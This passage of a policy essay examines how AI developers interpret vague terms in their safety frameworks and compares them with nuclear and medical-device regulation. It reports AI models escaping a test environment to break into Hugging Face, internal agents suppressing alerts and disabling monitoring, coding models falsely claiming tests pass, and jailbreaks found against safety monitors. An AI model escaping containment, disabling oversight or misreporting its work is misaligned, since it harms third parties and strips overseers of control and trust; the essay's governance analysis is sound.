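On the conditional reading, OpenAI needs the safeguards only if the model also has long-range autonomy. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard should address a risk in the neighbouring column, and the risk from misalignment depends on autonomy.

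The unconditional reading fits the wording better, because the drafters wrote other conditions into the safeguards column and could have mentioned autonomy there too. They limited the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment. Still, the conditional reading is a reasonable interpretation of the table's layout.

A second table, which complicates the argument, lists capabilities that OpenAI is still studying. One is long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to bring about a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. In response, OpenAI requires a "misalignment" safeguards report for any model with High or Critical capabilities in any tracked category. Taken literally, this covers every High model, autonomous or not, so it would have covered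 the models that OpenAI treated as High in biology, starting with ChatGPT agent in 2025.

But most of the other responses in that table make sense only once a model has the relevant capability. For example, the response to models that undermine safeguards refers to "the discovered capability". If the row on autonomy works the same way, OpenAI needs the report only for autonomous models. The column's heading, "Potential response", also makes it less clear that the report is a firm requirement.

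The two readings differ less in practice than they seem to. The framework lists claims that could show a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, and one is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. OpenAI could therefore have relied on GPT-5.3-Codex's lack of autonomy even under the unconditional reading, but it would have had to defend that claim in a Safeguards Report and persuade its Safety Advisory Group. Under the conditional reading, it needs no such report until somebody finds that the model is autonomous.

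### A clarification that arrived with the model

Late in the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal deployment of a High-cyber model needed the safeguards. It said it had meant them to apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

The choice of reading mattered because OpenAI did not claim to have adequate safeguards of this kind. It had been monitoring its internal models for five months, but not in real time, so the monitors couldn't stop a harmful action. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

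The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, which a California law, SB 53, now obliges it to follow. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson was "confident" that OpenAI had complied. OpenAI said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework's text "doesn't look ambiguous". The Midas Project added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

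OpenAI has a fairly good answer to Calvin, since *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out the same ambiguity in 2025, when nobody had a stake in GPT-5.3-Codex. But this also makes the timing harder to defend, because OpenAI could have settled the question months earlier and published its interpretation only alongside a model that benefited from it.

### Two standards of proof for one model

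OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex had a High cyber capability, but it treated the model as High because it could not rule this out. It gave "cannot rule out" a fairly definite meaning with three tests, which cover security competitions, flaws in web applications and simulated attacks on a network. OpenAI considers excelling on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for a High capability, so it can rule out High for a model that falls short on any of them.

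GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had judged its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, not consistent enough. On the test that OpenAI associates with consistency, the two models' scores were close, at 90% and 87%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that is a difference of about three attempts in 102. The gap was larger on the simulated network, where the new model solved 12 of 15 scenarios and its predecessor eight. But when Irregular, an outside security firm, ran another test of multi-stage attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges. A company looking for a reason to stay below High could have cited that result, and OpenAI chose the stricter classification anyway. (Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the finding less carefully. Fortune (2026) quotes his announcement that the model "hits" High.)

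OpenAI was much less cautious about long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no robust tests or cut-offs for this capability and had to rely on proxy evaluations. It then set the capability aside because it did "not yet have evidence" that the model had it.

There were some signs that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous, though. OpenAI wrote that the network simulations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult tasks even after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks of autonomous work. These signs don't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in OpenAI's sense, which includes manipulating people when an operation requires it, but it is hard to see how OpenAI could have ruled it out.

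OpenAI's definitions of High capability and long-range autonomy also overlap. A model can qualify as High by automating whole cyber operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. A model with that ability would seem to have much of what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy. OpenAI could answer that a model might automate a short operation and still fail at a long one.

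The table compares how OpenAI handled uncertainty in this case and in its later decision on Astra.

| Model and capability | What OpenAI reported | How OpenAI proceeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High cyber | passed all three tests, so cannot rule it out | as if the model had it |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, long-range autonomy | no robust test and no evidence yet | as if the model lacked it |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High self-improvement | test results rule it out | as if the model lacked it |
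| Astra, Critical cyber, 7 August | cannot rule it out | stricter controls and some pauses |
| Astra, Critical cyber, 1 September | the evidence shows that it meets the threshold | as if the model had it |

A company can have good reasons for using different standards of proof. Suppose a set of safeguards would prevent $1 billion of damage if a model has some dangerous capability, and would achieve nothing if it doesn't. If *p* is the chance that the model has the capability, the safeguards are worth their cost *C* when

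*p* × $1 billion > *C*.

Safeguards that cost $10 million are worthwhile if the chance that a system has the capability they guard against is above 1%, but safeguards that cost $200 million are worthwhile only if that chance is above 20%. A company that put the chance of each of two capabilities at 5% could reasonably guard against the one that needs $10 million safeguards and not the one that needs $200 million safeguards.

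Protection against misalignment can be expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August uses about 20% more computing power. But OpenAI did not make this argument in the system card. The possible damage from misalignment is also large, since OpenAI warns in its framework that an autonomous model could undermine the company's control of "all other risks".

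### When the models did act alone

An exception to a criterion is ad hoc if the factor used to justify it is relevant to nothing else, or if the developer counts that factor only when it helps the developer's case. Long-range autonomy is relevant beyond this exception because it affects both how much harm a model can do unsupervised and what work people can delegate to it. OpenAI wrote it into the framework in April 2025. To apply it consistently, OpenAI has to require misalignment safeguards for a High-cyber model that does have long-range autonomy.

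The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was probably such a case. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had classified as High, and a more capable unreleased model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argues that these models "clearly" had long-range autonomy and asks where the safeguards were. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

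OpenAI could keep its February reading and argue that the test the models were taking wasn't "large-scale internal deployment", though people would then have to interpret "deployment" as well. It could also say it hadn't known the models were so autonomous. That may be true, but it shows the danger of acting as if a model lacks a capability that the company has no good way to test.

OpenAI's practice has since moved closer to the unconditional reading. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI posted in November, says the company now monitors frontier models in "all internal deployments that use tools". If so, OpenAI's decision to monitor a model no longer depends on whether that model has long-range autonomy. But monitoring may not be enough. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported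 in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

California has acted on the attack but has not clearly taken a side on the framework's wording. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), from the end of September, describes a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity risks. In November the state sued, asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

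The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's office as calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and its opening paragraphs concern the attack rather than GPT-5.3-Codex. A court could therefore decide the case without settling what the framework required in February.

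### Who counts as Critical

Critics also asked whether the models that attacked Hugging Face had reached the Critical level. Johnston thought they had, on a plain reading. But he conceded that one definition of Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels", and that OpenAI might interpret this as requiring more serious flaws than those the models used. Nolan asked OpenAI, which did not answer directly.

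The critics' argument is stronger under the other definition of Critical, which covers novel strategies for attacking hardened targets, starting from only a high-level goal. The framework's examples of novel operations include those "involving novel zero-days", and the models did exploit a previously unknown flaw. But someone would still have to decide whether Hugging Face was a hardened target.

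On 7 August OpenAI stated that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical, but it gave no reasons in that announcement. It could have consistently cited the severity of the flaws the models found. Severity matters regardless of classification, because it affects what an attacker can do with a flaw. OpenAI later classified Astra as Critical after the model had found very serious flaws in a hardened operating system. If OpenAI had cited severity to keep GPT-5.6 Sol at High, the same factor would have counted towards a Critical classification for Astra.

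OpenAI does not seem to have given this reason publicly. When it summarised the Critical level in September, it described a model that can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", and left out the phrase about severity. OpenAI was probably simplifying for a general audience. But the models that attacked Hugging Face come closer to meeting the summary than the full definition, so readers might reasonably wonder which version OpenAI applied to those models.

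### A halt that may have ended at once

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. At that level, its framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In February, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because of similar uncertainty. By the same reasoning, it should have treated Astra as Critical and stopped developing it until it had specified those safeguards.

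OpenAI did less than that. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and said its measures ensured that "further development of this model happens safely and securely". It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began rolling the model out on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

OpenAI's best defence is that the halt lasts only until the company has "specified" what a Critical standard requires. Its August announcement listed stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and monitoring of Astra whenever it worked as an agent. If that list was the standard, the halt ended as soon as it began. The text allows this reading, and OpenAI did slow down considerably, but most people who read "halt further development" as a promise would have expected more. The framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk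 during development, which takes more than specifying a standard.

If a company designates a later model as Critical only once its safeguards are ready, the instruction to halt will never apply. The company could avoid this problem by treating a model as Critical whenever it cannot rule out that the model is. A halt costs much more than the safeguards OpenAI applied in February, so a company might reasonably want more evidence before ordering one. But failing to recognise a Critical model could do much more damage than failing to recognise a High one.

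According to the 2025 text, OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical, but it applied that text to Astra instead. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the document because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. As of mid-November, it does not appear to have published the new version. OpenAI's November post describes new processes, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. Reviewers still have to decide whether the protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access.

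### "Sufficiently minimize" in February and September

OpenAI also had to decide for both models whether safeguards against misuse sufficiently minimised the risk. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, it paid or invited testers to look for universal jailbreaks, which get forbidden answers to a whole set of requests. In 1,375 hours, testers found six that worked completely against one of OpenAI's monitors, or about one every 229 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about 10 hours. With up to 200 tries, that jailbreak produced forbidden answers to 77.8% of the requests in a test set.

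OpenAI decided that these findings should not block the release. It considered the remaining risk sufficiently minimised, mainly because jailbreaks would be hard to discover, other monitoring could still catch the people who used them, and the company could quickly fix those that became public. The institute's result suggests that OpenAI was rather optimistic about how hard jailbreaks would be to discover, although the institute's staff are far more skilled than most attackers.

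OpenAI was stricter about Astra than about GPT-5.6 Sol, at least on the test of cyberattack requests, where Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol as a High model, so it must have considered that model's safeguards sufficient too.

OpenAI may have read "sufficiently" the same way for both models, even though the more dangerous one had a higher refusal rate. To keep the remaining risk under the same limit, it would have to let fewer requests through as each successful request became more dangerous. In this test, 41% of requests got through to GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% to Astra, so on this measure alone, a successful request to Astra could be about 4.8 times as dangerous before the remaining risk exceeded that of GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI has not published such a limit, so outsiders can't tell whether it used one or just asked for better safeguards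 than last time.

There is also some evidence that OpenAI's reviewers do not pass every model under the criterion. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. It is less clear whether that model was less safe than earlier ones or OpenAI had become stricter after the summer's incidents.

### A limit of 50% and a model for coding

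xAI had a numerical cut-off and still ended up in a similar dispute. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives the Midas Project's account. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI's answer was that the limit didn't apply, because it had designed the model for coding.

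A model's use for coding could be relevant, because people mostly ask a coding model for software rather than statements of fact, so MASK may not measure the kind of dishonesty that matters most. But a coding model can also deceive its users, for instance by falsely reporting that a program passed its tests. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control may be greater for models that act on people's behalf, as coding models often do.

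The exemption is ad hoc unless xAI also treats a model's purpose as relevant in other decisions. It should give coding models a different honesty test, stop citing MASK in their favour when they score well, and apply the limit to Grok Code Fast 1 if people start using it for ordinary conversation. Writing the exemption into the framework, which was only a week old, would have been more convincing.

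xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it must be the rate of lying if it was just below the limit.) On a test with 1,000 questions, a score of 49% has a 95% interval from about 46% to 52%, so it would not clearly show that the model lies less than half the time. The number was still useful to outsiders. They can see that xAI made an exception for a score well over its limit, whereas a requirement of "sufficient" honesty would have left them arguing about whether there was an exception at all.

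### "Material" increases and "significant" uplift

Google's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

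The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further evaluations that confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on a new model, but this is unconfirmed.

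If "performance" includes results on any benchmark, a rise of 53.5 percentage points is a material increase by almost any standard. But Google might have meant only performance that bears on dangerous capabilities, and a model's skill at abstract puzzles is weak evidence of what it can do in biology or hacking. The phrase leaves unclear which kind of performance counts, as well as how large an increase is material, so a higher score on the same test wouldn't settle whether the phrase applies.

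Google's stated reason was that the underlying model hadn't changed. This would explain why Deep Think had much the same factual knowledge as Gemini 3 Pro, but longer reasoning may also make a model better at dangerous tasks. To address this, OpenAI's framework says that staff should test each model with its most capable settings.

To be consistent, Google would have to run new evaluations whenever the underlying model changes. If Gallagher is right about Deep Think, the reason Google gave in that case was false. The further evaluations may still have met Google's commitment, because Gallagher describes a commitment to evaluate a model and doesn't quote a promise to publish the results.

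Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5 is harder to judge. In June 2026 the company found that the model, without its safeguards, can "significantly uplift" well-resourced actors who want to cause harm, but concluded that it did not reach CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a different threshold, which concerned people with basic science backgrounds and did not require the weapon to be novel. The ability to "significantly assist" those people was enough to cross it, which is why the Mythos 5 decision can look inconsistent.

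Anthropic can answer that helping capable people with known dangers is different from enabling new ones. Novelty matters because existing treatments and detectors may not work against a new weapon. To apply this distinction consistently, Anthropic would have to place a model at CB-2 if it gave enough help with novel weapons, even if it was no better than Mythos 5 in any other respect. Anthropic would also have to specify how much help is enough. Otherwise it could accept ever more "significant" uplift without ever reaching the threshold.

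### Pressure to find that a threshold is not met

Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, as saying that under the old policy there was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If one of its models had crossed certain thresholds, Anthropic might have had to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe that this pressure led the company to make unreasonable determinations.

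He was explaining why Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, so he had some interest in describing the commitment's drawbacks. But he also admitted that commercial pressure affected the people making safety decisions at his own company, which makes his account more credible. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

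This kind of pressure influences reviewers most in borderline cases. They can't easily call a model harmless when it is far above a threshold. But when the wording leaves a case open, they can adopt the convenient reading in good faith and may not notice that they have been influenced. Less specific criteria leave more cases open.

Outsiders could look for a pattern. Suppose a company has made ten borderline determinations, and without pressure each was equally likely to go either way. The chance that at least nine would go in the company's favour is

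(10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 1%.

A single convenient reading is therefore weak evidence of pressure, but nine out of ten would be strong evidence.

The disputed determinations on OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic can't support this calculation because watchdogs and journalists picked most of them for looking suspicious. They also don't all favour the developer. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High on uncertain evidence and later designated Astra as Critical.

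In both of those cases, OpenAI had already prepared safeguards before it announced the classification. It chose the more lenient reading when the strict one would have required a longer halt or misalignment safeguards that it lacked. We would expect this pattern if reviewers face more pressure when a determination would trigger more burdensome requirements. But OpenAI could also explain it innocently, since under its framework, staff should start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal determination.

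Anthropic reduced the pressure by removing the commitment to pause. A company that loses less by admitting that a model is dangerous has less reason to avoid admitting it, so its assessments may become more accurate. However, the company would also have to do less after finding a model dangerous.

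## Whether outside interpreters keep case-by-case decisions consistent

In all of these disputes, the company that wanted to release the model also decided what its criterion meant. In many industries, a regulator, an auditor or a court interprets the criterion, and the company has to persuade them that its product passes. If outside interpretation keeps decisions consistent, loose wording may matter much less than critics think. Two American regulators, one for nuclear plants and one for medical devices, have interpreted loosely worded safety laws for decades, with rather different results.

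### "Adequate protection" at nuclear plants

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a reactor must provide "adequate protection" to the public's health and safety. The Act doesn't define the phrase, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has declined to define it by formula. In 1986, the NRC adopted the goal that a plant's accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people nearby already face, an added risk of roughly 1 in 2 million per year. But it doesn't use this figure to define "adequate protection".

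The NRC writes detailed regulations on matters such as emergency cooling, and presumes that a plant that complies with them is adequately protected. Its staff can therefore do most of their work without asking what "adequate" means. They have to ask when the NRC learns of a danger that its regulations don't cover and must decide whether to require changes, called backfits, at existing plants.

The NRC issued a rule on backfits in 1985. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued because the rule seemed to let the NRC weigh costs even when deciding what adequate protection required. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that this would be illegal. The court held that adequate protection does not have to mean zero risk, but that the NRC must ignore costs when it decides what level is adequate. The NRC may consider costs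 only when it requires more than adequate protection. The court struck down the rule because its wording was too vague to keep the NRC within these limits.

The NRC then wrote a clearer rule. Unless plants need a backfit for adequate protection, the backfit must substantially increase safety, and the increase must justify the cost. The Union sued again. It objected that as long as "adequate protection" had no definition, the NRC could still consider costs by classifying an expensive safeguard as more than adequate. In 1989 the court upheld the new rule. It held that the Act does not require a definition, and that the NRC may decide what the phrase means case by case, using its technical judgement.

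So the court left the phrase open but barred the NRC from considering cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. This makes some bad decisions easy to challenge, because the NRC can't defend a finding by saying that more protection would cost too much. But a commissioner could still weigh cost privately and give other reasons in writing, which was the Union's worry. AI developers could accept a similar limit. For instance, a safety framework could bar reviewers from considering a competitor's launch date when they decide whether safeguards are sufficient.

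The distinction mattered after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare equipment and procedures for cooling their reactors after an extreme event. It classed the order as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not consider costs. Its staff also recommended filters for the emergency vents of some older reactors, but classed them as an improvement beyond adequate protection, which meant weighing their cost, and the Commission did not order them.

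In 2019 the Commission turned the 2012 order into a permanent regulation. The staff had proposed also requiring plants to prepare for the larger floods and earthquakes that newer studies predicted at some sites. The five commissioners had the same phrase, evidence and earlier decisions to work from, but they split three to two in favor of dropping this requirement and dealing with those hazards plant by plant.

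An outside interpreter therefore doesn't guarantee a single answer, and new members could change the result. But the commissioners publish their votes and reasons, and the dissenters explain what they think the majority got wrong. People affected by a decision can often challenge it in court. The NRC also stations inspectors at the plants, so it doesn't depend entirely on what operators choose to report. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may have similar disagreements, but outsiders see much less of them.

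### How small comparisons added up for hip implants

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets a different kind of open criterion. Since 1976, manufacturers have been able to sell many medical devices by showing that each is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market (the predicate), rather than proving from scratch that it is safe and effective. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

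Once the FDA clears a device, the next manufacturer can use it as a predicate, so the comparisons form chains. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one chain in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), starting from DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. Its ancestry went back through nearly a hundred devices and more than five decades. The earliest devices included metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, a type surgeons had largely abandoned.

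The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in August 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years. By then surgeons had implanted about 93,000 ASR hips worldwide, including a related model that the FDA had not cleared.

Each comparison in such a chain can be reasonable. A slightly larger ball or a slightly shallower cup may not seem to raise a new safety question. But a device at the end of the chain can combine many changes that nobody has tested together.

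The same thing can happen when the criterion is a single number. Suppose reviewers accept any device whose failure rate is at most 5% higher than its predecessor's. If the predecessor fails in 1% of patients, the new device can fail in 1.05%, a difference few trials could detect. After 20 comparisons, the failure rate could be 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7 times the original, even though every reviewer applied the test correctly. If the reviewers had compared each device with the first one, they would have rejected the third, whose failure rate would be about 10% higher.

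The drift occurred even though the FDA, as the outside interpreter, is independent of the manufacturers. In 2011, an Institute of Medicine panel concluded that the problem lay in the criterion, because showing that a device is equivalent to an earlier one doesn't show that it is safe. The panel recommended replacing the process. The FDA kept it, but in 2016 began requiring direct evidence of safety and effectiveness for metal-on-metal total hips.

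Release decisions could drift in the same way if reviewers pass each model because it is only a little more dangerous than the last. A developer can prevent this by comparing every model with the same baseline. Anthropic's May 2025 threshold, for example, used the online resources available in 2023. A fixed baseline becomes less realistic over time, since attackers in 2030 will have better tools than those in 2023, whatever any one company does. A developer that wants to move the baseline can at least say so and publish results under both the old and new baselines.

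The factor model of precedent partly protects against drift, because a new decision has to fit all the earlier ones, not only the latest. Decisions could still drift when reviewers judge whether a factor is present. For example, a developer that has counted 5,000 customers as "limited access" could accept 5,500 the next time and 6,000 after that.

### Who interprets under the AI laws

The main AI laws leave the first interpretation to the developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". Developers must explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

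The law defines a catastrophe more exactly, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But a developer has to deal with "foreseeable and material" risks of such an incident, and the law doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material. One company could ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of 60 deaths while another treats it as material, and both could claim to follow the law.

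California's attorney general can ask a court to fine a developer that breaks its own framework. The court may have to interpret the framework to decide whether the developer broke it, but this happens after the release, if at all. Gallagher notes that when the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, no independent body could settle the dispute before the model shipped. The attorney general also doesn't have to explain a decision not to act, so a complaint that leads to no action leaves no precedent.

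Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. That seems likely, because an official who sees only public documents can easily spot a missing framework but will struggle to show that a developer interpreted the word "sufficiently" more generously than last time.

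Outsiders can examine some of developers' reasons. Developers must publish a report with each new model, including summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and the law firm ZwillGen says that a system card can serve as this report. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. A developer must also publish a justification if it materially changes its framework, but if it only interprets the same words differently, it can argue that it has changed nothing.

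New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A court could then have judged the risk, as the NRC does, instead of whether the developer had followed its framework. New York dropped the ban when it brought the law closer to California's.

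The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Developers that sign it must explain how they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. In general, they have to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also leave an "appropriate" safety margin. Developers still choose the tiers and the margin, but they have to send their frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a developer to improve its safeguards or withdraw a model, and fine it if it refuses. The public may see less than the regulator, since developers have to publish summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

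From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* calls this requirement the main difference between the Illinois law and those of California and New York.

| Law | Who can challenge the developer's reading | What the public sees |
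|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | the attorney general, through a court | the framework, summaries of risk assessments, justifications for material changes |
| New York RAISE Act | the attorney general, through a court | the framework and reports on new models |
| EU Code of Practice | the European Commission, subject to the EU's courts | summaries, where needed |
| Illinois SB 315 | an independent auditor, in its report | a summary of the audit |

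The Commission comes closest of these outside interpreters to having the NRC's power, because it can reject a developer's criterion as well as punish a broken promise. It has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, so there is no record yet of how consistently it uses them.

### How much detail to require

*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes California's SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets developers design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies some power to check it.

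Singer and his colleagues list the level of detail required in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The state could, for example, ask a company only to state that it tests for biological risks, or it could ask for the test, the cut-off and what happens when a model exceeds it. More detail would give the attorney general more to enforce, but it would also give companies a reason to promise less.

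They don't present SB 53 as finished, and they say that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. The law has a way to change, since a state department must recommend updates every year, as Lawfare explains. (Some of the contributors now have a stake in the outcome. One writer has moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives reports of AI incidents, and an adviser, Dean Ball, to OpenAI.)

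Developers have started to separate their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. On this account, the law binds Anthropic to the vague framework but not to the detailed policy.

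OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. It says its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its regulatory obligations. According to OpenAI's announcement, the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The company says the Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal requirements. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, someone would have to decide whether the promise was part of the framework that SB 53 obliges it to follow.

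A fair argument for having two documents is that a company might write a more ambitious voluntary policy if a missed target won't lead to a lawsuit. But the arrangement also lets the developer choose which of its promises the state can enforce, which removes much of the benefit that critics expected from making frameworks enforceable.

The fines are also small. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at almost $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company took in $1 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53, about every 26 minutes. A lawsuit can hurt a company in other ways, but the fine itself would hardly affect a decision about a major release.

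### Dean Ball's defence of open wording

Ball says that prescribing so little is arguably a strength of SB 53. As Gallagher summarises his view, AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to work out the best technical standards, so the people who build the technology should take the lead. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the law similarly when it passed, as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

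Ball had given a more specific reason in 2024, after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. On a Lawfare podcast, he said that publishing safety plans would have helped to clarify the bill's standard of "reasonable care". Courts often judge reasonable care partly by what others in the same business do, so practice gives the open criterion its meaning, as defenders of precedent would hope. If five developers publish plans to test each model for 500 hours and a sixth tests for 20, a court can compare the sixth with the others.

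Common practice can also be too lax. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats missed weather warnings because they had no working radio receivers, and they lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable because an entire industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An outside interpreter such as a court can rule that everyone's safeguards are insufficient, but only after someone has suffered damage and sued.

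Gallagher accepts that lawmakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but she objects that current laws let the regulated companies write them. She thinks an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass.

The objection is sound for loosely worded promises. If a company promises in its framework to use safeguards that it "considers appropriate", an auditor can check little more than whether somebody at the company considered them.

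An auditor could also check whether a company has interpreted its own wording consistently, which other outsiders can't do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing broadly enough to include this, since auditors would check a company's claims and also judge its practices against standards. (Ball is a co-author, so he isn't against outside scrutiny.) According to MINT Research's description of the framework, credible audits depend on deep and secure access to information that isn't public. To check consistency, an auditor would need the company's records more than its wording. An auditor who could read every internal report behind a company's last ten determinations could ask why monitoring counted in favour of one model and not another.

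Outside testing is another possibility. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article from Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verifiers, compares it to a crash test of the product, as opposed to an audit of whether a lab kept its word. This would bypass a loose framework, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a pass. In one pilot, Google DeepMind arranged for an outside evaluator to test a model with prompts that Google couldn't see.

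Gallagher's model is financial auditing. A private body with technical expertise writes American accounting standards under a federal regulator's oversight, so companies don't write the rules that auditors check them against. But accountants agree much more on how to measure profit than AI researchers do on how to measure uplift. For now, a similar body for AI could more easily write standards for what developers must record and disclose than for how much risk is acceptable.

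### Auditors whom the developer pays

Outside interpreters may be lenient if they depend on the companies they judge. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposals under which the government licenses private verifiers, but developers choose and pay them. A verifier that often rules against its customers may lose them to one that doesn't. Letting developers choose could also make decisions less consistent across the industry, since each company could pick the verifier whose reading of "adequate" it prefers.

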